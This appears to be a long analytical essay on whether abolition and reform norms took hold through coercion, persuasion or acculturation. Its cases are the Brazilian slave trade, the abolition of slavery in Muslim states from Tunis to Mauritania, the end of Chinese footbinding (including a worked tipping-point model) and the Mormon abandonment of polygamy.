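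*Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* points out that Brazil banned the slave trade in 1831. The historian Niall Ferguson's account, in which Britain "simply sent a gunboat" and Brazil obeyed, does not explain why a ban worked in the 1850s after one had failed in the 1830s. Only Brazilian officials could permanently police thousands of miles of coast and plantations, and in the 1830s provincial revolts had left the central government too weak to try. By 1850 the government had recovered, and many planters had fallen deeply into debt to the Portuguese merchants who sold them slaves, which divided the two groups that had protected the trade.

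Leslie Bethell, who wrote the standard history of the abolition of the Brazilian slave trade, concludes that the British navy at the very least greatly accelerated Brazil's own efforts to end it. Jeffrey Needell gives more credit to Brazil's Conservative ministers. They had close ties to the planters and had defended slavery in public, but they put the survival of the Brazilian state ahead of a long-term supply of slaves. Needell thinks that if the Liberals had been in power, British pressure would probably have led to political chaos and war.

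These historians explain why Brazil was able to comply, but they give little reason to think that it was persuaded. The Council of State worried that a conflict with Britain would paralyse commerce, encourage the slaves to revolt and leave Brazil exposed in a coming war with Argentina. The foreign minister, Paulino, told the deputies that the civilised world had turned against the trade and that it would be shameful to continue it for long. This appeal to acculturation may have made surrender easier to accept, but he made it while British warships were raiding the coast.

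Brazil had no large abolitionist movement when it suppressed the slave trade in 1850. One emerged only decades later, and slavery lasted until 1888. The main reason for the delay was probably that so many free Brazilians depended on slavery. Slaves grew the export crops and worked in the cities as porters, dockers, servants and water carriers. Planters and merchants dominated politics. In its dependence on slavery, Brazil was much more like Barbados, where the Quaker objectors had failed, than like Pennsylvania.

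British pressure may also have held Brazilian abolitionists back by making their cause look foreign. It had that effect in France, where Kaufmann and Pape found that abolitionists had to distance themselves from the British in the 1840s, and rough searches of Brazilian ships caused similar resentment. But by forcing Brazil to close the trade in 1850, Britain probably made it easier for abolitionists to persuade Brazilians a generation later. Brazil's enslaved population could not maintain its numbers without imports, so fewer and fewer people would have a stake in slavery.

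In the best-known estimate of what Britain achieved, Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the Atlantic slave trade, and independent French and American decisions with the rest. British patrols captured some 1,600 ships carrying about 150,000 people, but Gwee and Tan find that the patrols had at best a modest effect on the trade until Brazil's law of 1850 closed its main market. The 80 per cent is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much of the trade ended under British pressure, but it overstates what Britain could have ended without governments in Brazil and Cuba that were able to enforce a ban.

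### Self-interest and empire

French and American critics at the time suspected that Britain wanted to search ships in order to control the seas. A related suspicion is that Britain, having given up slaves itself, wanted to stop its competitors from using them.

Kaufmann and Pape have a good answer to the second charge. By the late 1830s only Cuba and Brazil still imported slaves on a large scale, and cutting off their supply of slaves would make sugar more expensive for nearly everyone in Britain. The West Indian planters would have gained, but they had lost their political influence by then. Some Britons also had money in Brazilian slavery, including the slaveholders, merchants and bankers whom Mulhern (2018) studies in *After 1833*. The naval bases in West Africa did little to help Britain control the seas, since they lay far from the valuable trade routes and had almost no use except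 against slavers.

Prestige is harder to dismiss as a motive. Like Brown, Blackburn traces the elite's interest in abolition to the loss of the American colonies. In *Gunboat Abolitionism*, he adds that in 1807 Parliament did not want the United States to get credit for acting first. These motives made abolition useful to Britain's rulers but did not make it profitable. Lester goes further and reads Kaufmann and Pape as concluding that the campaign was self-interested humanitarianism. Their article does say that politicians supported it to stay in power, but the politicians were responding to voters who cared about slavery and were paying for the policy themselves.

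The link with empire developed gradually, as abolitionists saw the patrols fail and looked for ways to stop the trade at its source. In 1838 Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the cause in Parliament after Wilberforce, proposed treaties with African chiefs, along with trading posts and model farms that would make selling crops more attractive than selling people. The government sent an expedition up the Niger in 1841, and fever killed many of its members. Naval officers also worked on shore to try to bring West Africans closer to British ideas of civilisation (Wills 2012).

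British action against the slave trade at Lagos ended in conquest. Missionaries complained that slavers were seizing African Christians, and in 1851 Britain intervened to install a ruler who would cooperate against the trade. It intervened again in 1853 and annexed the town in 1861. Even History Reclaimed, a group that defends Britain's imperial record, accepts that action against slavery sometimes led to imperial rule.

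By then governments had a precedent for using force in the name of humanity. *Possibilities and Limits of International Cooperation* describes abolitionism as a guiding norm for "civilisational" action in the nineteenth century. Abolitionism gave European states a respectable reason to take over African territory whose rulers had never had a say in the norm. When those states divided up most of the continent in the 1880s, Britain's old antislavery stations finally gained some strategic value as coaling stations and routes into the interior. Kaufmann and Pape point out that nobody could have foreseen this in 1807, or even in 1860, so the later conquests are poor evidence of why the campaign began.

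## Abolition in Muslim societies, from Tunis in 1846 to Mauritania in 2007

Muslim states mostly abolished slavery later than Britain did, and often after a stronger state had pressed them to. Bernard Lewis, a historian of the Middle East, thought they could hardly have done it without such pressure. *Islam, Slave Agency and Abolitionism in the Middle East and North Africa* quotes his explanation that holy law authorised slavery, and that for a Muslim, forbidding what God permits is almost as serious as permitting what God forbids. Yet some Muslim scholars concluded from the same scriptures that God had never wanted slavery to last. They did so while European states were pressing their demands through consuls and warships, so it is hard to tell how much the religious argument achieved by itself.

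| Date | What changed | Pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1846 | Tunis abolishes slavery | British consuls shelter runaway slaves; France is conquering Algeria next door |
| 1857 | The Ottoman Empire bans the African slave trade | British diplomacy |
| 1873 | Zanzibar closes its slave market and bans the trade by sea | Britain threatens a blockade |
| 1897 | Zanzibar ends the legal status of slavery | Britain controls the government |
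| 1962 | Saudi Arabia abolishes slavery | American calls for reform; Egyptian propaganda against the monarchy |
| 1981 | Mauritania abolishes slavery | Protests by descendants of slaves; criticism from abroad |
| 2007 | Mauritania makes slaveholding a crime | Local campaigners, under a newly elected government |

Zanzibar, an island sultanate off East Africa, is the plainest case of dominance. Sultan Barghash signed the treaty of 1873 after the British consul warned him of a blockade. The sultan who ended legal slavery in 1897 owed his throne to a British bombardment the year before. Slaves still had to apply to a court for their freedom, and concubines could not apply on the same terms until 1909.

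The Ottoman government had more room to bargain. In 1855 rumours of a ban set off a revolt in Mecca, where a leading scholar declared such a ban contrary to holy law. The ban of 1857 exempted the surrounding region, the Hejaz. The empire allowed the trade in white Circassian women to continue for another half-century. Many of these women went to elite harems, and any interference with harems affected a man's authority over his household.

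In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Faisal announced abolition in November 1962, soon after meeting President Kennedy. Egypt was then backing republicans in neighbouring Yemen against the royalists Faisal supported, so the monarchy had reason to look modern. In his programme, Faisal argued that Islamic law encourages freeing slaves and that slavery as then practised no longer met the law's conditions. The government offered owners compensation.

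In Mauritania, descendants of slaves did the most to make the government act on slavery. Some of them founded a movement called El Hor ("the free") in 1978, and in 1980 it protested against the sale of a woman in the town of Atar. The military government arrested the movement's leaders, then abolished slavery and promised to compensate the owners.

### Why Tunis moved first

Tunis belonged to the Ottoman Empire but largely governed itself, under a ruler called the bey. Ahmad Bey ended slavery in steps. In 1841 he banned the export of slaves and closed the slave market, which cost him more than 30,000 riyals a year in tax revenue. The next year he declared that everyone born in the country was free, and in January 1846 he abolished slavery altogether.

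He asked the senior religious scholars for a legal opinion only afterwards. *Ahmad Bey's 1846 Istiftāʾ* (Montana 2023) sets out the case he put to them. Most owners treated their slaves badly, which the law forbade. Many of the slaves came from lands south of the Sahara where people had long been Muslims, and no Muslim could lawfully enslave another. Slaves were also running away to foreign consulates, which harmed the public interest. The bey argued that people should give up a permitted practice if it was leading them into forbidden ones. He did not claim that slavery itself was unlawful.

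Both chief muftis, scholars who issue legal opinions, agreed. Muhammad Bayram replied that he had already freed his own slaves, and Ibrahim al-Riyahi said there was nothing to add (translated in Van der Haven, 2006, *The Bey, the mufti and the scattered pearls*). These replies do poorly on the right-of-reply test, because the bey had already announced his decision and warned that he would not rule in favour of any owner who contested it.

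The reference in Bayram's letter to a treatise by Ahmad Baba is better evidence of conviction. Ahmad Baba, a scholar from Timbuktu, had argued in the early seventeenth century that traders were selling free Muslims as slaves. Doubts about this trade were therefore two centuries older than British pressure, although Ahmad Baba accepted the enslavement of unbelievers.

Montana thinks that the bey abolished slavery mainly to protect his country's autonomy. After France invaded Algiers in 1830 and the Ottomans took direct control of Tripoli, any dispute with a European consul could become an excuse for interference. In 1842 a slave woman fled to the Austrian consulate, and the consul demanded to deal with her master in person. The bey refused and asked what right the consul had to address one of the bey's subjects. The British consulate sheltered far more runaways, over a thousand in a single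 year by one visitor's estimate. Abolition would end such disputes because consuls would have no runaway slaves to protect.

L. Carl Brown, a historian of Tunisia (not the Brown who studied the British campaign), believed that the bey wanted Europe's rulers to accept him as one of them, which would be acculturation. The bey's letter to the British consul, Sir Thomas Reade, is consistent with this, since in it he prays that Tunisian and British opinions will always agree. He also condemns slavery for reducing people to the level of animals, and he may well have meant it, because his own mother had been a slave from Sardinia.

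The bey had not persuaded his subjects. In 1853, when he was paralysed, members of the ruling class began importing slaves from Istanbul and the Levant. His successor, Mohammad Bey, refused to recognise the decree and sent for slaves for his own use. A later treaty with Britain, printed in The Gazette, committed the bey to "use his utmost efforts" to find and punish offenders, but slaves continued to arrive until the late 1880s. According to *Slavery in Tunisia between prohibition and permissibility (1846-1890)* (2025), part of society saw slavery as part of the natural order. Tunis therefore fails the persistence test for the first forty years. France, which had occupied the country in 1881, had it issue a second decree against slavery in 1890.

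Slaves did more than the law to end slavery in much of the region. They rarely revolted, because most lived scattered among individual households, but they ran away and went to court. Ottoman officials had once helped owners recover runaways, but by the end of the nineteenth century a runaway could almost always expect to be freed. In 1881 Egypt's interior minister told the Cairo office that issued certificates of freedom to give one to every applicant. Slavery collapsed as slaves left and their owners could no longer bring them back. *Islam, Slave Agency and Abolitionism in the Middle East and North Africa* attributes the change in official policy partly to European pressure and partly to governments extending their control over private households for their own reasons.

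### From regulating slavery to condemning it

Abolition faced a religious problem because the Qur'an regulates slavery without forbidding it. Bashir's *Slavery, Abolition, and Islam* traces how scholars came to read the Qur'an as an antislavery text. In a talk about the book, Bashir (2025) counts roughly thirty verses that mention slavery. Several recommend freeing slaves as a good deed or as atonement for a sin, and none tells Muslims to enslave free people.

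The law that jurists later built on the Qur'an was much more favourable to slavery. It recognised two sources of slaves, birth to a slave mother and capture in war. All four Sunni schools of law let a commander kill, free, ransom or enslave his captives. They relied on verse 47:4, which says captives should be released, either as an act of grace or for a ransom. The verse mentions no other option, so commentators drew on the hadith, the reports of what Muhammad said and did, to add enslavement.

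The jurists also gave slaves several ways to become free. An owner could promise freedom on his death or let a slave buy it in instalments. A woman who bore her owner's child became free when he died, and the child was free from birth. Al-Sarakhsi, a famous medieval jurist, considered a case in which an enslaved Muslim and a free non-Muslim both claimed the same child as their own. He awarded the child to the non-Muslim, because the child would then be free and might still choose Islam later.

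Reformers thought such rulings showed a preference for freedom that earlier scholars had not taken far enough, while their opponents thought they formed a complete system that worked as God intended. One nineteenth-century writer argued that abolition would deny future generations the chance to do good by freeing a slave. Others asked how a modern reformer could know better than the founders of the schools of law, none of whom had abolished slavery.

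Sayyid Ahmad Khan, writing in India in the 1870s, took the most radical position. He argued that verse 47:4 should be read literally, so Muhammad had abolished enslavement in the seventh century and scholars had misread the text ever since. Khan distrusted much of the hadith and openly blamed the scholars. They called him a British puppet and spread a rumour that he had become a Christian. At least two of them published defences of slavery as lawful and beneficial.

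Muhammad Abduh, who became grand mufti of Egypt in 1899, made a more cautious case. He accepted that early Islam had permitted slavery, but argued that the religion had narrowed the ways to enslave people and widened the ways to free them, so that slavery would die out within a few generations. The Qur'an describes a "steep path" that includes freeing a slave, and Abduh took this as a call for abolition. He blamed despotic rulers for slavery's survival.

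Abduh's argument won. Bashir suggests that this was partly because Abduh wrote in Arabic rather than Urdu, and partly because he made the conclusion easier for scholars to accept. Khan had asked them to admit that their predecessors had been wrong for over a thousand years, whereas Abduh cited classical rulings to argue that they had been on the right side all along.

Abduh's version is historically doubtful. Bashir notes that classical scholars praised the freeing of individual slaves but never named abolition as a goal. Many thought that the ranks of master and slave reflected God's rule over creation. But abolitionist readings of the Bible are also recent, and a new reading can still be sincere.

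### Did the pressure produce the argument?

Clarence-Smith argues in *Islam and Slavery* that the Islamic abolitionism that emerged from the 1870s was "no mere response to Western pressure". It grew out of a wider movement to return to the original texts, where reformers were surprised to find so little support for slavery. The Druze, a small sect in Syria, had already abolished slavery in the eleventh century, and the Mughal emperor Akbar had restricted it in sixteenth-century India.

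Some of the arguments that Clarence-Smith collects owe little to European ideas. The Moroccan scholar Ahmad al-Nasiri reasoned that no war since the Prophet's companions had been a true holy war, so nobody had lawfully enslaved a captive since then. He concluded that all slaves should go free, because no living slave could be shown to descend from those first captives. In the 1900s a movement in what are now Nigeria and Niger demanded complete abolition to fill the earth with justice before the last judgement.

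Ehud Toledano, a historian of Ottoman slavery, has criticised the sources behind Clarence-Smith's account. Treatises and legal opinions are limited evidence because they show that somebody made an argument, but not that many owners heard it or that any ruler acted on it. *Islam, Slave Agency and Abolitionism in the Middle East and North Africa* finds an antislavery critique among Ottoman, Iranian and North African elites that never became dominant in the nineteenth century. It finds more hostility to slavery among the poor, who risked enslavement themselves. During Iran's constitutional revolution, for instance, the sale and kidnapping of village girls from Quchan became a symbol of misrule.

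Clarence-Smith accepts that colonial governments, client rulers and secular politicians pushed through the laws, and he credits religious reform with getting people to obey them. This is a smaller claim for the reformers than his phrase about Western pressure suggests. He argues that slavery persisted where reform failed, typically in a belt from Mauritania through Sudan and Arabia to the borders of Afghanistan. This is plausible but hard to prove, because many of those places also had weak governments and few other jobs for freed slaves.

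The timing suggests that Europe at least raised the question. Khan's and Abduh's interpretations appeared decades after Britain began its treaty and naval campaign against the slave trade. Both men worked in countries where Britain held power or soon would, and Bashir thinks direct contact with colonial rule produced the loudest calls for reform. But this pressure did not dictate how scholars answered. They could have gone on defending slavery, as some did, or treated abolition as a concession to force.

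Rashid Rida, Abduh's student, opposed slavery but thought that Europeans and Americans had abolished it out of self-interest. He asked how people who exploited India and kept non-white Christians out of white churches could believe in equality. His criticism suggests that acculturation to Europe is a poor explanation of why he, at least, opposed slavery.

The scholars' debate also did better on the right-of-reply test than the laws did. Defenders of slavery published their case, called Abduh and Rida the "Protestants of Islam", and could draw on a thousand years of authority, but they lost. The contest was unequal because by the twentieth century most governments had turned against slavery and its defenders had begun to sound apologetic. Some scholars probably adopted Abduh's reading because it spared them a choice between their religion and the modern world. Still, reflection played a larger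 part in this debate than in the treaties and decrees.

### The Islamic State revives slavery

In August 2014 the Islamic State, a jihadist group that had seized large parts of Iraq and Syria, captured Sinjar, home of the Yazidis, a religious minority. It enslaved thousands of Yazidi women and children. For a time no other government could enforce its laws there, so the episode tested whether Muslims rejected slavery for their own reasons or only because states and treaties forbade it.

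Islamic State asked its scholars about enslaving Yazidis before attacking them, according to Brookings' *Satan's Slaves*. The scholars replied that the law allowed it because Yazidis were polytheists and did not belong to any religion the Qur'an protects. The group's magazine, *Dabiq*, presented the decision as restoring part of holy law (Al Arabiya, October 2014). Fighters who had taken part in the attack handed over a fifth of the captives and divided the rest among themselves. The group claimed that Muslims had stopped enslaving people because they had strayed from true Islam, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Islamic State seeks to justify enslaving Yazidi women and girls in Iraq*.

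*Dabiq* also cited Muhammad's prophecy that the end of the world would be near when a slave girl gave birth to her master. The magazine argued that this could only serve as a sign if slavery had disappeared first. The Islamic State thus assumed that other Muslims had abandoned slavery, and was proud to be the exception.

More than 120 Muslim scholars had already written an open letter to the group's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, in September. According to the summary in the Wilson Center's *Muslims Against ISIS Part 3*, they replied that Muslims must treat Yazidis as "People of the Scripture", with a protected status like that of Christians and Jews. They also said that nobody may reintroduce slavery, because it was "abolished by universal consensus".

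The full letter follows Abduh closely. It describes abolition as one of Islam's aims, quotes the verse about the steep path, and accuses the Islamic State of reviving slavery, which holy law had worked to undo. It adds that Muslim countries have signed conventions against slavery. Consensus is a source of law in Sunni Islam, so the scholars could treat a rule about a century old as binding. Critics of Khan had appealed to an older consensus to defend slavery.

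The scholars' answer is good evidence that the norm has become part of mainstream Islamic teaching, but weaker evidence of what ordinary Muslims believe. Its argument from the status of Yazidis would not by itself rule out enslaving people whom no scripture covers. The argument from consensus does rule this out, but a group that thinks the consensus itself is a deviation has no reason to accept that argument.

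A few respected scholars have stopped short of condemning slavery in principle. Bashir quotes Taqi Usmani, a prominent Pakistani jurist, who wrote in 2015 that Islamic law still permits taking slaves within limits. Usmani does not want anyone to do so, because states have agreed through the United Nations to give up slavery. On this view, the prohibition lasts only as long as the agreement, so the norm has not been internalised. Abul A'la Mawdudi, who founded the Islamist party Jamaat-i Islami in 1941, also refused to reject slavery in principle, and Clarence-Smith thinks that his refusal inspired later calls to bring it back.

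### What the law now covers

Mauritania abolished slavery in 1981 but set no punishment for keeping slaves. The law of 2007 made slaveholding a crime punishable by five to ten years in prison, and a new law in 2015 raised the maximum to twenty. The courts have been slow to apply these laws. They first convicted a slaveholder in 2011, for keeping two young brothers, and sentenced him to two years, less than the minimum. As in Tunis, many officials lagged behind the law, but this time local campaigners, some of them descended from slaves, demanded that the state enforce it.

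Gaps in the criminal law on slavery also exist outside the Muslim world. Schwarz and Allain found no criminal law against slavery or the slave trade in 94 states, nearly half the members of the UN. Britain's Parliament created a specific offence of holding someone in slavery only in 2009, and France made enslavement an ordinary crime in 2013, both after Mauritania. A missing offence often means that legislators thought the problem belonged to the past, or that prosecutors could rely on laws against kidnapping, assault or trafficking. It leaves victims worse protected, but it is poor evidence of what people believe about slavery.

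Estimates of the number of people in "modern slavery" need similar care. The usual figure, which Bashir also cites, is about 50 million. It includes forced marriage as well as forced labour, so most of these people are not slaves in the sense that the bey of Tunis or the sultan of Zanzibar would have recognised. The figure does show how much coercion continues despite the ban on legal ownership.

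The Taliban's 2026 regulation is a more direct challenge, because a government has again treated slavery as a legal status, 45 years after Mauritania abolished it.

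## The end of footbinding in China

By the end of the nineteenth century China, like Tunis under Ahmad Bey, was under foreign pressure but not foreign rule. Britain, Japan and other powers had defeated it in war. In those years Chinese families began to give up footbinding, a centuries-old custom, and by 1950 hardly anyone still bound a girl's feet.

Mothers did most of the binding, usually starting when a girl was between five and eight. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie 1996) describes how they bent the four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel and kept the foot tightly wrapped day and night to make it about four inches long. The first six to ten years were extremely painful, and some girls developed gangrene or died. A milder form bent the toes but did not break the arch, so a woman could later unbind her feet.

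Footbinding probably began with court dancers in the tenth century, then spread to the upper classes and later to ordinary families. By one rough measurement from 1835, 50 to 80 per cent of Chinese women had bound feet, depending on the area. The anthropologists Bossen and Gates estimate in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* that nearly 200 million women had bound feet in the nineteenth century, but they warn that the records are so poor that any total is partly guesswork.

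### Old objections and new societies

The Manchus, who conquered China in the seventeenth century and founded the Qing dynasty, did not bind their daughters' feet. In 1665 they tried to abolish the custom among the Chinese, with severe penalties, but failed completely. An edict of 1847 also failed. Influential Chinese scholars condemned footbinding throughout the nineteenth century, also without success.

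Not all missionaries opposed footbinding at first. According to *Anti-Footbinding*, a chapter written during the campaign, the Roman Catholics and the American Episcopal Church had once thought it wiser to conform to Chinese custom. But in 1874 a group of missionaries founded a society for their converts and borrowed a method from the American campaign against alcohol. Members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

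Western women founded the Natural Foot Society in Shanghai in 1895 to reach the non-Christian elite. Local opposition broke up the first societies that Chinese people started, but Chinese reformers set up the Anti-Footbinding Society in 1897, and it eventually had 300,000 members. In 1908 a committee of Chinese women took over the Natural Foot Society.

The state then acted against footbinding, but hesitantly. In 1898 the reformers Kang Youwei and Liang Qichao persuaded the emperor to ban it, but the court soon withdrew the ban and revived it only after 1900. The Nationalists banned footbinding again in 1912, after the revolution. Later regimes, including those of several warlords, sent soldiers or inspectors to fine families whose daughters had bound feet.

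Families in the coastal cities mostly stopped binding girls' feet in the first two decades of the twentieth century, but many in the inland countryside continued into the 1920s and 1930s.

### A promise about marriage

Mackie, a political scientist, thinks footbinding lasted because it was a convention, like driving on the left. Each family's best choice depended on what other families did. If a mother left her daughter's feet natural, the girl might never marry, so even parents who disliked the custom followed it. A missionary reported in 1865 that some Chinese thought binding was useless but felt they had to do it to secure a proper marriage. A group of families could safely stop together if their children were willing to marry one another. The pledge created such groups because it covered sons as well as daughters.

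In an invented example, 100 families marry their children to one another, and *x* of them leave their daughters' feet natural. Natural feet are worth *x* − 30 to a family, which rises with *x* because a girl with natural feet has better marriage prospects when more families accept her. Binding is worth *x*/4, which also rises with *x* because bound feet are more of a distinction when fewer girls have them.

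| Families with natural feet (*x*) | Value of natural feet | Value of binding | Value of binding after a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | 0 | −15 |
| 20 | −10 | 5 | −10 |
| 30 | 0 | 7.5 | −7.5 |
| 35 | 5 | 8.75 | −6.25 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | −5 |
| 100 | 70 | 25 | 10 |

When every family binds, each gets 0, and a family that stopped alone would lose about 30. If 30 families stop together, they break even, and any larger group gains. Suppose 35 families take the pledge. Each of them gets 5, but the custom survives because the families that still bind get almost 9 and have no reason to join. A pledged family could also gain by going back to binding. Mackie points out that the pledge was public, so a family that broke it damaged its honour.

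Natural feet become the better choice for everyone once *x* passes 40, the tipping point. The 35 pledged families can recruit more members, or they can lower the tipping point by convincing people that binding is more harmful than they had thought. If everyone comes to believe that it does 15 units more harm, binding is worth *x*/4 − 15 and the tipping point falls to 20. Since 35 families have already pledged, all the others then do better by joining them. A campaign could therefore change opinions for years without changing what parents did, and then end the custom very quickly.

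The evidence on how quickly footbinding ended fits this prediction. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. Mackie later learned that villagers in Senegal who had not heard of the theory had reinvented the pledge as a way to end female genital cutting. Their success shows that pledges can work, but not that pledges ended footbinding.

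The societies' limited reach is a problem for this account. Their 300,000 members were fewer than one in a thousand of China's population, and almost none of the village women Gates interviewed remembered hearing propaganda. Mackie replies that the societies could have influenced villages indirectly, through the example of the elite and through families who married into neighbouring areas. That is possible, but it makes it much harder to test whether the pledge explains the end of footbinding in the countryside.

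### A stain on the nation

The convention account explains how families could stop footbinding, but not why reformers succeeded in the 1890s after two centuries of failure. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's answer, in *The Honor Code* (2010), is that the old arguments against footbinding became effective when educated Chinese began to see the custom as a national disgrace. In a talk about the book, WGBH's *How Moral Revolutions Happen*, he recalls being puzzled by this motive, since there are much better reasons not to cause little girls intense pain.

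Appiah defines honour as a right to respect under a shared code. In his Carnegie Council lecture *Citizenship Within and Across Nations* (2013), he adds that people share in the honour of groups they belong to, so they can feel ashamed of what their country does. It also matters whose respect they want. Chinese families saw small feet as a sign of good breeding, while foreigners saw them as a curiosity or a horror. The foreigners' opinion began to matter to Chinese officials and scholars once they wanted foreigners to respect China.

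There is good evidence that reformers thought this way. *Review of The Honor Code* reports that foreigners were sending photographs of bound feet around the world while China was suffering military and commercial defeats. Kang argued to the emperor that footbinding shamed China before the West and weakened the country by limiting women's work. In 1895 John Fryer held a contest for Chinese fiction about the country's "evil practices". *Bound Feet Travel* (Huang 2020) finds that the entrants who wrote about footbinding had a foreign observer in mind.

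This looks like acculturation, but people can be ashamed of a practice and also believe it is wrong. Discussing "honour" killings in Pakistan, Appiah says that people must understand that a practice is wrong to see why it makes their country look bad. Some Chinese reformers may likewise have been convinced by the old arguments against footbinding and needed shame only as a motive to act.

Appiah's account is much weaker for the villages. He says in the talk that footbinding took about twenty years to end. That timeline fits the coastal cities and Tinghsien, but many inland mothers were still binding their daughters' feet decades after the first edicts. Few of them could read, and they had little reason to care how China looked to foreigners.

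### What girls did with their hands

Bossen and Gates instead ask how poor farming families could support daughters they had crippled. They answer that bound girls worked, and that binding kept restless children sitting still so that they could spin and weave for many hours a day. If this was the purpose of binding, families should have stopped when machine-made thread and cloth became cheap in the local market, whether or not they had heard of the campaign.

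CNN (2017) reported that the two anthropologists interviewed nearly 1,800 elderly women and found that footbinding lasted longest where making cloth at home was still profitable. One of the women, aged eighty in 2008, remembered her mother binding her feet when she was seven. Her mother said nobody would want her with such big feet, then sat her down to spin. At least in that family, marriage and work were both reasons for binding.

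*Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) tested the economic account on a larger scale, using interviews with 4,973 women in Sichuan and 2,710 in eleven other inland provinces. Of those born before 1943, 57 per cent had had their feet bound at some time. After allowing for birth year, county, family wealth and other factors, the paper estimated that girls who made goods for sale or exchange were 1.24 times as likely as other girls to have bound feet in the eleven provinces, and 1.05 times as likely in Sichuan.

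These ratios understate the connection in Sichuan because they compare probabilities, which cannot rise much when most girls have bound feet anyway. In both samples, the odds of being bound (the chance of being bound divided by the chance of not being bound) were about 1.6 times as high for girls who did such work as for other girls, judging by the coefficients in the two regressions.

A stronger objection is that the result for the eleven provinces was no longer clearly significant when the researchers re-estimated it on thousands of random resamples. Bound girls also spun no more thread per day than girls with natural feet. If mothers bound girls' feet to get more work out of them, we would expect bound girls to spin more, although binding may have made girls start work younger or sit at it for longer, which a day's output might not show.

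The survey offers little evidence that bans worked in the countryside. Two-thirds of the women who answered had heard of a ban as girls, but they were just as likely to have had their feet bound as the women who had not heard of one. Inspectors and fines often led women to unbind their feet for a while and then bind them again.

The data also pose a problem for Mackie's account. Earlier research on the same women found that, for most of them, bound feet made no significant difference to whether they married or married into a richer family. But a convention depends on what parents expect, and many of these women believed that binding led to a better marriage. They also grew up when the custom was already collapsing, so natural feet could have hurt a woman's marriage prospects more a generation earlier.

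### How the causes compare

The researcher Rose Hadshar compared these explanations in a short review, based on about a week's reading of secondary works in English. Hadshar thinks the campaign probably hastened the decline in cities by years, possibly decades, but that it made little difference to the timing in rural areas. On this view, economic change made the custom almost certain to decline in the first half of the twentieth century. Even if girls' handwork was less important than Bossen and Gates believe, factories would eventually have preferred workers who could stand and walk easily.

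This division between town and country seems about right, but some of the evidence is too fragile to support "almost inevitable". The first societies appeared before large imports of foreign yarn, and by 1911 machines still spun only about a quarter of China's yarn, so cheap yarn is unlikely to explain why the campaign began. It could still have helped the campaign succeed in the ports, where the mills and the reformers arrived at about the same time. Nobody has survey data from the coastal cities that could separate their effects.

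The explanations can also work together. If cheap cloth makes binding less valuable, it lowers the tipping point in Mackie's model, as propaganda does. The economists Xinyu Fan and Lingwei Wu, whose work Conversable Economist summarises, add that the imperial civil service examinations had made marriage more competitive, because men who passed could rise quickly. The government abolished the examinations in 1905, which reduced the reward for binding while other changes were increasing its disadvantages.

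The end of footbinding is therefore weak evidence of moral agreement among villagers. Many of the women still believed that bound feet helped a girl marry well, even as families stopped binding. The fact that the custom never returned does not show that people had come to think it wrong either, because once nearly every girl has natural feet, no family gains by resuming binding, whatever its members think of it.

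Acculturation probably explains much of the change among the reformers. Hadshar argues that both the campaign against footbinding and the economic changes depended on contact with foreign countries, and that footbinding would have lasted decades longer in an isolated China. Foreigners' opinions were hard to ignore because their countries had won wars against China, so this acculturation was also a mild form of dominance.

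Foreign influence on footbinding in China was still very different from coercion. Japan ruled Taiwan and ended footbinding there by enforcing a ban, according to *Footbinding, Industrialization, and Evolutionary Explanation*. No foreign government could enforce a ban in China, and opponents of reform were free to resist, as they did when they broke up the early anti-footbinding societies. The reformers also had Chinese arguments against footbinding that were much older than the missionary campaign.

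Foreign power thus had more influence on when the reformers succeeded than on what they believed. Chinese critics had been making a good argument against footbinding for generations, and foreign power helped it prevail. But shame before stronger countries is not a reliable guide to which customs should end, since foreigners could just as easily have ridiculed a harmless one.

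## Norms imposed by a stronger power: Mormon marriage, occupied Germany and Japan, and Afghanistan

Foreigners could shame China's reformers over footbinding, but they could not write China's laws. The US government could write the law in Utah, and the Allies could in occupied Germany and Japan. In Afghanistan after 2001, foreign armies protected a government that wrote women's rights into law. Force clearly played a large part in introducing these norms, but it is harder to tell whether and when people came to believe in them.

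### The Mormon Church gives up polygamy

From 1852 the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (the Mormon Church) openly taught that God approved of men having several wives. Most members never practised polygamy. *The History of Polygamy* (Embry 1994) reports that 40 per cent of families in the Utah town of St. George did in 1880, but only 5 per cent in South Weber.

Congress banned plural marriage in the territories in 1862 but did not enforce the ban during the Civil War. Mormons believed that the Bill of Rights protected the practice as part of their religion. In 1879 the Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the law may interfere with conduct but not with belief.

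Congress then took the vote from convicted polygamists in 1882. In 1887 it required plural wives to testify against their husbands and let the government seize the church's property, and the Supreme Court upheld the 1887 act in May 1890. The court also upheld an Idaho law that denied the vote to Mormons who had only one spouse but believed in polygamy. Lyman, in *Manifesto (Plural Marriage)*, considers the Idaho ruling the most crucial development. By then the government was punishing belief as well as conduct, although the court had said in 1879 that the law could punish only conduct.

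Many church leaders went into hiding, and one president of the church died in hiding. In September 1890 his successor, Wilford Woodruff, issued the Manifesto. He promised to submit to the law and advised members not to enter any marriage the law forbade, but he did not call polygamy wrong. In a later speech, included in the Wilford Woodruff Papers, he also argued on practical grounds. He acknowledged that many members felt "badly tried" by the Manifesto, and asked them which was the "wisest course" when the law and sixty million people were against them.

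At first many leaders thought the Manifesto had only suspended plural marriage, according to the church's essay *The Manifesto and the End of Plural Marriage*. An incomplete church ledger lists 315 marriages performed outside temples between 1890 and 1903. Of these, 25 were plural marriages, performed mostly in Mexico. In 1904, while the Senate was investigating whether a Mormon apostle could keep his seat, the church threatened to excommunicate anyone who entered or performed a new plural marriage. It later expelled one apostle who refused to stop. Many couples already in plural marriages stayed together until they died in the 1940s and 1950s.

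Mormons now condemn polygamy more often than they condemn abortion or sex outside marriage. Pew Research Center's *Mormons in America* (2012) reports that 86 per cent of 1,019 American Mormons surveyed called polygamy morally wrong, 2 per cent called it acceptable and 11 per cent said it was not a moral issue. Religion News Service's *Polygamy's becoming more acceptable* (2017) reports that just under 15 per cent of 1,155 Mormons surveyed in 2016 called it acceptable. The two surveys offered different answers to choose from, which may explain part of the apparent rise, but both found that few Mormons accept the practice.

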